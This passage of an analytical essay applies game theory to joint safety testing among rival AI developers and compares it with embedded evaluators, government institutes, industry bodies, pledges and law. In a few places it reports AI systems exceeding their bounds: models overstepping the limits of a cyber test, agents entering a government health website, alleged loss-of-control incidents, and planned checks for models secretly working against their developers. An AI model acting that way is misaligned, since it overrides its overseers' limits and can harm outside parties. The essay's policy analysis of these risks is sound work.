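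Some field evidence is more favourable. In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld (2010) studied 49 groups managing forests in Ethiopia. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had healthier forests, partly because those members spent more time on patrol. Price-fixing cartels are a less flattering comparison. Their members are firms that can't enforce their promises in court. In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow (2006) found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year. Cheating ended some, but the bigger difficulties were new competitors and the need to adjust the agreement when conditions changed.

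The habit of giving slightly less than others do probably does carry over to companies, because it doesn't depend on conscience. A manager would find it hard to explain to the board why a rival is getting more access than it gives. Each company can also believe in good faith that it owes less than the others. When OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work in August 2026, Anthropic answered that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right, but if every developer reasons this way about testing, the total amount of testing falls.

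### When staying pays in a repeated game

If companies mostly follow their interests, their reason to stay has to come from what they expect to gain in later rounds. Suppose all four developers in the example have joined and test each other in every round of releases. A developer that stays gets 6 a round. One that quietly leaves gets 12 a round until the others notice and stop testing for good, and 0 after that.

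Let *δ* be how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. A steady 6 a round is worth 6/(1 − *δ*) today. If the others notice a developer's departure after one round, that developer gets 12 and nothing afterwards, so staying is worthwhile if *δ* is at least 0.5. If they take two rounds to notice, the developer gets 12 + 12*δ*, and staying is worthwhile only if *δ* is at least 0.71. If they take three rounds, *δ* must be at least 0.79.

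A developer can effectively leave joint testing without telling anyone, for example by selling a version of its model that differs from the one it submitted. Retesting the public version soon after launch can reveal the difference before the next round of testing starts.

The chance that there will be no next round threatens participation more than ordinary impatience does. The race could end, a law could replace the agreement, or a member could be taken over. With quarterly rounds and a discount rate of 12% a year, impatience alone lowers *δ*, the weight a developer gives the next round relative to this one, only to about 0.97. A 25% chance of no next round lowers *δ* to about 0.73, which is barely enough to sustain cooperation when detection takes two rounds. A 40% chance lowers it to 0.58.

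Meeting the minimum also doesn't guarantee cooperation. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette varied the payoffs and the chance of another round. When cooperation was only just sustainable in theory, most experienced participants still didn't cooperate. Cooperation took hold when the future mattered clearly more than the minimum required, so developers should aim well above that minimum.

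All these figures assume that the other three developers stop, although they would be better off carrying on. If they carry on, staying is never the better choice, however patient a developer is.

### What makes leaving more attractive

The following table changes one thing at a time in the example. The last two columns show how much weight a developer must give the next round to stay, if the others stop once they notice it has left.

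| Situation | Staying pays | Leaving pays until noticed | Minimum *δ*, noticed after one round | Minimum *δ*, noticed after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Close race: the leaver takes 1 from each of three rivals | 6 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Large lead: joining costs the leader 14 instead of 10 | 2 | 12 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Coming listing: an early launch earns 6 extra, once | 6 | 18, then 12 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
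| New outsider takes 3 from each member that waits for tests | 3 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The table leaves out a second effect of a close race. Developers who think the finish is near expect fewer rounds to follow, so *δ* falls just as the reward for launching early rises. If everyone knew which round was the last, nobody would have a reason to test in it. They would then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they would have no reason to test in that round either, and so on back to the first. Real developers don't know when the race will end, which helps keep them in the agreement. Similarly, Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner found in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986) that firms have most reason to break an agreement when the current prize is large compared with later ones, as it is for a developer with an exceptional model.

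A leader has no reason to stay at any *δ* if joining lowers its payoff by more than 16, because it would then do better outside the agreement. Similarly, if a newcomer takes more than 6 from each member that waits, all four would do better to stop. A company that never signed can therefore make the agreement unworkable, even if the four members chose sensible terms, as many cartels did.

The effect of a stock-market listing is harder to judge. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) reported that whichever of Anthropic and OpenAI listed first could gain an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centres and talent. The table represents this kind of one-off prize with an extra 6. Anthropic later raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

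After a developer goes public, the pressure to avoid delaying releases comes from shareholders and large payment commitments. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The $69.8 billion due within 12 months is slightly more than a year of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the company needs to keep growing, and delayed releases make that harder. But it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, so a two-week wait would hardly threaten it.

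Public shareholders can't dictate Anthropic's decisions either. The Tech Portal reports that the seven founders control 50.1% of the vote and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment and not to "bend to either business or political pressure". Less than two weeks later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, which is some evidence that he meant it. A listed company without Anthropic's voting structure might find it much harder to pause.

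A listing can also strengthen the reasons to stay. Suppose investors punish a developer that is known to have left the agreement, so that its payoff in each round after the others stop is −4 instead of 0. The minimum *δ* then falls from 0.50 to 0.375.

### Signs of decline short of exit

A developer that wants to do less will rarely resign, because resignation is public. It can instead remain a member and give its rivals a worse test. In the example, a developer that does half of what it promised pays 5 instead of 10 and gives everyone a benefit of 2 instead of 4. Its net gain rises from 6 to 9, while each of the others' falls from 6 to 4.

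| Sign | What members can record | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Older models | Whether a newer model is already in use or about to launch | The newer model is still changing |
| Shorter windows | Working days of uninterrupted access | A technical failure |
| Narrower access | Limits on requests, tools, reasoning text and tests without filters | A recent security breach |
| Late or thin reports | Days from the last test to the report, and findings held back | A real dispute about the results |

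Each change may look too small to argue about, but they add up. If the model's relevance, the length of access, the depth of access and the usefulness of the report each fall by 10%, and these reductions multiply, members get only about two thirds of the original test's value.

Independent evaluators have already met some of these problems. SecureBio had its access to Astra shortened. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings might reveal trade secrets. A rival developer would probably face stricter limits, since it could make more use of those secrets.

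The 2025 exercise left out GPT-5 because of timing and o3-pro because of a software problem, and neither omission suggests bad faith. Members should therefore avoid reading too much into a single sign. They should record these measures from the first round, along with the reasons each developer gives at the time, and look for a trend over several rounds.

### Graduated penalties

If the only penalty is to end the agreement, members will overlook small lapses. Suppose one developer does half its share. The other three get 4 each if they ignore this and 0 if everyone stops, so they will probably ignore it. If they cut their own testing by half instead, all four get 3. This lowers the payoff of each of the three by only 1 and removes the offender's advantage. A developer that expects this response will do its full share if *δ* is at least 0.5, the same minimum as for outright exit. But the public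 gets less testing, so a fine is better if the members have agreed on one.

A fine has to be large enough to deter lapses even though some go unnoticed. A developer gains 3 by doing only half the work, so if members detect half of such lapses, the fine must be more than 6.

In *Governing the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied communities that had managed fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for generations. The successful ones typically began with small penalties and raised them for serious or repeated offences. A small fine could work because most people were willing to follow the rules as long as others did, and the fine showed that someone was checking. Among AI developers, a published notice might be enough of a penalty for a late report, but it wouldn't deter a developer from deliberately giving its rivals an old model to test in order to protect a launch.

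Firms have also kept agreements going with mild penalties. David Genesove and Wallace Mullin's *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001) uses notes from the meetings of American sugar refiners who ran a cartel in the 1920s and 1930s. Some members cheated, but the others retaliated only mildly and the cartel survived. The refiners used their frequent meetings to work out whether someone had cheated or misunderstood the rules. Developers can settle disputes the same way, but not for the cartel's purpose, because the courts later condemned the arrangement.

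Experiments also support penalties. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) let people pay to reduce the earnings of others in their group after seeing what each had contributed. In groups that stayed together, most members contributed everything by the last round, whereas contributions without punishment fell towards zero. But when Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) repeated the experiment in 16 cities, in *Antisocial Punishment across Societies*, they found that in some places people also punished those who gave more than they did. A developer with an embarrassing test result might similarly punish the rival that tested it most thoroughly. A neutral body should therefore decide on penalties, using the records of access and reporting.

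### Benefits for members only

A benefit that developers lose when they leave can help keep them in, even if the others would carry on testing without them. Suppose membership brings an extra 3 a round, which raises the payoff from staying to 9. If the others stop testing when a member leaves, the minimum *δ* falls from 0.50 to 0.25. If they carry on, leaving still yields 12 against 9, so the benefit would have to be more than 6 to keep everyone in.

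One existing example is the information that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share on attempts to distill their models. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), they began sharing it through the Frontier Model Forum in the spring. Leading developers evidently value this information enough to cooperate with rivals. Withholding it from an outsider also does less direct harm to the public than withholding a safety warning. There is no evidence yet that it has kept a company in the Forum, let alone in joint testing.

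The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a stronger precedent. It phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricts trade in them between members and outsiders. Every country in the United Nations has joined. Barrett gives the trade restrictions much of the credit, but cheap substitutes and payments to poorer countries also helped, so it is hard to say how much the restrictions achieved alone.

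### Renewal dates and notice

A fixed term lets members revise their agreement before a dissatisfied developer leaves. Adjusting agreements was one of the main difficulties for the cartels that Levenstein and Suslow studied. Starting a new term can also revive effort. In *Why Free Ride?* (1988), James Andreoni ran a public-goods experiment in which contributions declined over ten rounds. When he unexpectedly told participants that they would play again, contributions jumped back up in groups that stayed together.

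Members may put in less effort as the end of the term approaches, as some of Reischmann's participants did in their last rounds. Developers can reduce this risk by deciding on renewal well before the term ends. For instance, if members vote one year into a two-year term, they always have a year of testing left.

A notice period also helps. If a departing developer has to announce its exit one round ahead and keep testing until then, the others can stop when it does. The departing developer never collects the 12, and if the threat to stop is credible, staying is better at any *δ*. A developer could break the notice rule too, but it would lose any deposit and could not claim to have followed the exit rules.

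### Letting a developer return

A temporary stoppage can be enough to deter a developer from leaving, and a permanent end to testing is a harsh and unconvincing threat. Suppose the other three stop testing for a set number of rounds after a developer leaves, then readmit it. The developer gains 6 once by leaving and loses 6 in each round of the stoppage. One round is never enough, because a later loss counts for less than a gain now. Two rounds are enough if *δ* is at least 0.62, and three if it is at least 0.54.

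The three also have a better reason to carry out this threat. If they continue without the fourth developer, they each get 2 a round for as long as it stays away. If they stop for two rounds and it then returns, they each get nothing for those two rounds and 6 a round afterwards, which is better when *δ* is above 0.58. This reason holds only if they are confident that it will return.

All four developers would still gain by ending the stoppage early, but a return fee gives the other three a reason not to forgive too quickly. If *δ* is 0.8 and the returning developer pays one round after leaving, the fee must exceed 7.5 to cancel the developer's gain of 6 from leaving. A fee of 9 would give each of the others 3. The returning developer would accept this fee if it believed the alternative was no testing.

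Members also need to allow for mistakes, since a failed connection can look like a refusal. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber (2012) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players' choices were sometimes reversed by error. When the gains from cooperation were large enough, successful strategies waited for more than one apparent defection before retaliating, and later returned to cooperation. For joint testing, this favours a warning after the first missed deadline and suspension after a second. A developer that releases a model while its rivals are still waiting for access leaves no room for such a mistake, so its suspension should start at once.

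## Choosing between joint testing and other ways to coordinate

Suspending a developer from joint testing puts little pressure on it if it can have its models checked elsewhere. By late 2026 developers had several other options. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, British and American institutes were testing models for their governments, and three developers were planning a standards body. Some of these arrangements could replace joint testing, while others could support it, for example by repeating disputed tests or penalising a developer that leaves.

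The same five questions apply to each way of coordinating: who runs the tests, what the testers can see, who may refuse, what happens to a developer that refuses, and what the arrangement has found or changed so far. For joint testing, most of the answers come from the OpenAI–Anthropic exercise of 2025. The two rivals tested each other's models through an API, and either could have refused without penalty. Both found faults, but the models were already on sale, so the findings could not affect their release.

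### Evaluators inside the company

Six METR employees have been embedded at Anthropic as evaluators since October 2026. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

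Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted. Outside testers have often had less freedom to publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes evaluators who could publish only after the developer had reviewed their work and possibly redacted it.

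METR is the only evaluator with this much access to Anthropic. In the lowest of the company's three access tiers, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

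OpenAI divided the work among four organisations in November. ITPro reports that Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings. Depending on the task, these evaluators may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

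No company is likely to show a competitor its source code, so embedded evaluators are suited to finding dangers that appear during training or internal use. A two-week test just before launch would find these dangers too late.

The evaluators' independence is less secure than their access. Anthropic and OpenAI each choose who reviews them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR accepts no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, but it accepts access and tokens (free use of the models), which it needs for its research. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consultancy that announced a large business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025.

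The team's small size is another limit. Anthropic compared its arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replied that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." A team that size can run a good test, but it can't monitor everything a company as large as Anthropic does.

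### How one pledge led to another

In a 12 September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised his company would do the same. METR began work at Anthropic about a month later, and OpenAI announced its four agreements in November.

This differs from the four-developer example of joint testing, where a developer that goes first loses 6 and gives its rivals no reason to follow. An evaluator doesn't sell a competing product, so a developer gives up less by hosting one. Suppose it gives up 2, after counting the trust it earns from customers and officials, and every developer, including the host, gains 3. The first developer to host an evaluator then comes out ahead by 1 even if nobody follows, and each developer that copies it also gains 1 by doing so, so none of them needs a conditional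 commitment.

If all four developers did this, each would get 10, compared with 6 from joint testing. Joint testing would be worth adding only if rivals found enough faults that the evaluators had missed. At a cost of 10 per member, each additional model tested would have to add more than 2.5 to every developer's payoff. Rivals could achieve this if they have attack methods or computing power that no evaluator can match, but neither company has published a comparison.

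OpenAI had other reasons to act. It linked the agreements to the White House Accord, which it had signed on 29 September, and it was under pressure over the Hugging Face breach. ITPro reports that California sued the company in the same week, alleging about 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Anthropic's pledge probably led Altman to make his promise sooner, but he might have made it anyway. His promise is even weaker evidence that OpenAI would give Anthropic access to an unreleased model if Anthropic went first.

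### What deep access has revealed

METR had already spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, stressed that this study was separate from the embedded evaluators. The study still shows what an outsider can learn from internal data, staff interviews and test scores for unreleased models.

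The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

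A rival testing through an API could not have found this, because the evidence came from how Anthropic's staff worked and from models that nobody outside the company could use. The public can't check most of it either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them, arguing that the details would help other developers go faster.

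The effects of these reviews are less clear. In May, METR (2026) wrote in an updated review of an earlier risk report that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines anticipated in the review. Five days after the November reports, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The timing doesn't show that METR prompted the statement, since Anthropic had its own data and was preparing its own assessment.

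METR has also tested several rivals at once. *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's summary, describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning in early 2026. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control over the public report.

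A common evaluator tests each model once, so nine developers with one new model each need 9 evaluations, instead of the 72 needed if every developer tests every other's model. No developer sees another's model, so distillation by a competitor is no longer a concern. The drawback is that everyone relies on one team's judgement. If each tester catches 80% of faults, a single evaluator would miss 20% of them, while three rivals making independent mistakes would together miss less than 1%.

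A shared tester can also repeat the same mistake at several companies. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a cyber test. ITPro has since traced incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations by one testing firm, Irregular.

If a common evaluator such as METR had access to every developer, it could also support joint testing by announcing whether Anthropic's promises to delay apply, without revealing the evidence. Redactions would matter less because the other developers need only a yes or no. They would have to trust METR more than they trust one another, which they probably would.

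### Testing by governments

Government institutes were testing unreleased models well before Musk made his proposals. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, describes the results. The two institutes ran separate tests of hacking, biology and software development during a limited period of access. OpenAI received the findings before it released o1 on 5 December, and the public received a summary on 18 December.

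The results were mixed. The American institute tested o1 on 40 public hacking challenges, and o1 solved 18 of them, while the best comparison model solved 14. Three of the 18 were cryptography problems that none of the other models could solve. On the British institute's beginner-level challenges, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model 46%. On the British institute's software tasks, o1 scored 50% and the best comparison model 67%. On the American institute's software tasks, o1 did about as well as the best comparison model.

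The institutes warned that small differences might be within the margin of error. They had to adapt their software because the version of o1 they received had trouble using tools, and said a better-adapted version might have scored higher. They published no British findings on biology. The exercise is evidence that two testers asking different questions can form different impressions of the same model, which is a reason to have several testers. It gives no sign that testing altered the release.

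Government testing is better than joint testing for nuclear, biological and other subjects that involve secret information, because governments have knowledge that competitors lack. The National Security Agency helped the American institute with its hacking tests, and staff from the National Institutes of Health helped with biology. A government institute also gains nothing from delaying a developer's product, so its warnings deserve more trust than a rival's. And a developer that gives a government access to its model makes no agreement with a competitor that could breach competition law.

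However, both institutes depend on developers' consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, which uses the names the institutes adopted in 2025, describes the company's agreements with them as voluntary. A developer that declines loses goodwill and perhaps some useful findings.

The American institute has also been unsettled. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the resignation of its director, Chris Fall, had left it without a permanent head (*Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In October, President Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, but the force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Britain has been giving its institute a larger role. In September, the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung, the institute's newly appointed vice-chair,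 would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

An institute with enough staff could repeat disputed tests or hold the sealed copies of findings. It should offer every developer the same terms so that none gains a bargaining advantage.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum helps AI developers share information but doesn't test models. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to misuse or steal them, and capabilities that could endanger the public. Each company decides what to test and learns only what the others choose to report. The only penalty for staying out is losing access to the shared information.

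The Forum's clearest result so far is the exchange of information about distillation that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began in 2026. Sharing information suits companies that face a common attacker, because each benefits from warning the others and none has to show them a model. It is a poor way to find out whether a member has overlooked or is hiding a fault.

In joint testing, members could use the Forum to warn one another about faults. But xAI was not a member in July 2026, so its warnings would have to go through another channel.

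### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a stronger body, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI said publicly on 15 September that it was working on such a body with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) repeated that timetable on 28 September without independently verifying it. All three reports describe only a plan, so the Authority has no record by which to judge it.

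*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李, gives the fullest account of the Authority's intended work. The Authority would certify auditors, support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and specify how developers should carry out their voluntary promises. Its planners had not decided whether it should also test models itself. Some thought the American institute was too small for the growing workload and wanted to supplement the tests it already runs.

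Hassabis, who proposed the idea, argued that the industry should provide most of the funding because top researchers and large-scale testing are expensive. The founders also had a practical reason to go ahead without the government. According to 李, a draft White House order on a public-private regulator stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it, and officials told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

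The founders modeled the Authority on FINRA, the body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business because American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises its work. The plan for AI has neither required membership nor a government supervisor. Until a law or large customers make membership necessary, a developer could leave the Authority as easily as it could leave joint testing.

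Gomez, the Cohere co-founder who objected to large companies writing the rules, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Others quoted by 李 fear that the Authority will become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, whose weights anyone can use. The planners expected to leave Meta and many open-model developers out of the first evaluations but bring them in if their models became capable enough.

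Leaving smaller companies out spares them the cost of testing at first, but the founders would then write standards that could later bind them. If they join, a test that costs the same for everyone takes a larger share of their budgets. On the other hand, a developer that publishes its weights can't recall them, so testing before release is worth more for an open model than for one that can be withdrawn. These developers also risk less by showing a competitor a model they are about to give away. The fairest answer to Gomez would be to give smaller companies votes on the standards, publish the criteria and charge fees in proportion to revenue.

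Auditors' independence raises a similar problem. According to 李, the planners were considering Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, among others for scientific adviser, although they had not approached everyone on their list. If she took the post, the head of an evaluator would advise the body that certifies evaluators, on behalf of companies that METR assesses.

If these problems can be solved, the Authority would suit tasks for which joint testing relies on trust. It could set alarm levels in advance, certify the neutral engineer and hold members' deposits. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, and remarked that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new one.

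### Public pledges

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page pledge that Trump signed on 29 September with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent outside evaluator and make a board committee responsible for acting on the results. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

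The pledge is voluntary, and the National Law Review points out that it sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and has no rules about who counts as an independent evaluator. It also doesn't require companies to publish their audits. A company could choose a friendly evaluator, keep the report private and still claim it honoured the pledge.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly welcomes the Accord, suggests that the FTC could punish a company that breaks its public promise. This could also help joint testing, because if members announced that they would submit the model they planned to sell, secretly submitting a different one might count as deceiving the public. The FTC could not use this argument against a company that openly withdrew or had never made a promise. Cato also asks what would happen if a new leading developer declined to sign.

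So far the Accord's main effect has been to give its signatories a reason to hire evaluators, as OpenAI acknowledged when it announced its agreements. It also got both xAI and Meta to accept outside review in principle, which no testing agreement between rivals has done. A pledge like this is suitable when companies can agree on a general aim but not on the details, though it is too vague to serve as a fallback.

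### How a rule for everyone changes the choice

In the four-developer example, a law that requires everyone to test means no developer can get 12 by staying out. Each gets 6, and none has to worry about whether the others will sign, leave or return.

The law must set the expected penalty for refusing higher than the gain, so a developer that would gain 6 by refusing must expect a penalty of more than 6. Lawmakers could also keep joint testing and exempt its members from a government test. If that test reduced an outsider's payoff by 7, from 12 to 5, the outsider would do better to join. This is a stronger fallback than anything the members could arrange on their own, because the government test applies only to developers that refuse and the members don't have to stop testing.

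The EU already has powers of this kind. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, among other duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and ask for access to the model's source code. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk and can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue ($1.8 billion for a company with $60 billion in revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher.

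These powers apply to companies that refuse voluntary arrangements. In 2025 Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice, which explains how developers can comply with the Act, but it was still bound by the Act. The law is less useful against a developer that doesn't sell in Europe, and officials still need people who can carry out difficult tests.

Audit laws, such as the one in Illinois, make outside checks mandatory. Auditors often check whether a company followed its own procedures, while joint testers examine how the model behaves. A company can follow its procedures and still release a dangerous model, so an audit can't fully replace testing. But an audit would be a good way to check that members of a testing agreement had submitted the right model and deleted their rivals' data.

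Australia announced a broader duty on 10 November, after OpenAI's agents got into a government health website. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), every frontier developer operating in the country would have to allow independent evaluation, and a new regulator could impose "significant penalties". The government had not yet published a draft law, a start date or the threshold at which developers would be covered.

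A rule in one country may not be enough to make a developer accept evaluation. If refusing meant losing a market worth 2 to the developer, its payoff from refusing would fall only from 12 to 10, and it would still refuse. If four such countries adopted the same rule, that payoff would fall by 8 to 4, and the developer would do better to accept.

### When weak regulation reduces safety

A rule for everyone can also make matters worse. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer that builds an AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Both can spend money to make the system safer or better at its task, and they share the revenue. Before they start, a regulator may set a minimum safety level for one or both.

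A low minimum that applies only to the specialist can leave the final product less safe than no regulation at all. Suppose that without a rule, the developer contributes 6 points of safety and the specialist adds 2, for a total of 8. The regulator then forbids the specialist to sell anything below 7. The developer can now cut its own contribution to 3, because it knows that the specialist will have to add 4 to reach the legal minimum. The product falls from 8 to 7, and the specialist pays for twice as much safety work as before. (The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is the one in the model.)

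Laufer and colleagues find the opposite when strong enough standards apply to both companies. Each can then rely on the other to do its part, and both can end up better off than with no rule. The regulation works like the binding contract that two developers in a prisoner's dilemma would want.

The model concerns a developer and its business customer, not two competing developers, so it doesn't show that weak regulation would damage joint testing. But it is a reason to place testing duties on the companies that build AI models, as the EU's rules for general-purpose models do, and not only on the hospitals and banks that use them.

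A weak rule that applies equally to all rivals need not undermine a stronger agreement between them. Suppose the law requires 40% of full testing and the four members have promised full testing. A member that drops to the legal minimum gets 9.6 for one round instead of 6. If the others then do the same, everyone gets 2.4 in each later round. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if *δ* is at least 0.5, exactly as it was without the law, because the law reduces the gain from cheating and the later loss in the same proportion. The greater danger is that a government may consider the problem solved once it has passed a weak law.

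### Which arrangement for which job

Joint testing is the best choice when rivals have skills or tests that nobody else has, when they can protect their secrets, and when each would stop if the others did. If secrecy is the main obstacle, a common evaluator can test all the developers' models without showing any developer a competitor's model. If the danger involves classified knowledge, a government institute is the better tester. If a capable developer refuses all voluntary arrangements, only a law can bind it.

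If an agreement fails, the most workable fallback is for each developer to host an evaluator that also works at its rivals. This keeps testing going and could benefit a developer even when others refuse. It would not punish the developer that caused the failure, so for that members need either a regulator or customers who insist on tested models.

| Arrangement | Who tests | What they can see | Who may refuse | What follows refusal | Found or changed so far |
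|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint testing | Competing developers | Outputs and some reasoning, in 2025 | Any developer | Whatever fallback the members have agreed | Faults in public models in 2025; no known effect on a release |
| Embedded evaluators | Non-profits and specialist firms chosen by the developer | Internal systems, with exclusions | Any developer | Public criticism | No embedded reports yet; METR's separate study found that Anthropic had understated its acceleration |
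| Government institutes | Public officials and scientists | Models before release, for a limited time | Any developer | Loss of goodwill | Mixed results for o1; no known effect on its release |
| Frontier Model Forum | Each member tests its own models | What other members report | Any developer | No access to shared information | Exchange of information on distillation |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Undecided | Undecided | Membership rules undecided | Enforcement powers undecided | Nothing yet |
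| White House Accord | An evaluator chosen by the company | Not specified | Any developer | No penalty; possible FTC action if a signatory breaks its promise | Gave OpenAI a further reason to sign with evaluators |
| EU AI Act | The developer, and the AI Office or its experts if needed | Information, the model and source code on request | Only a developer that stays out of the EU market | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal of the model | Duties since August 2025; power to fine since August 2026 |
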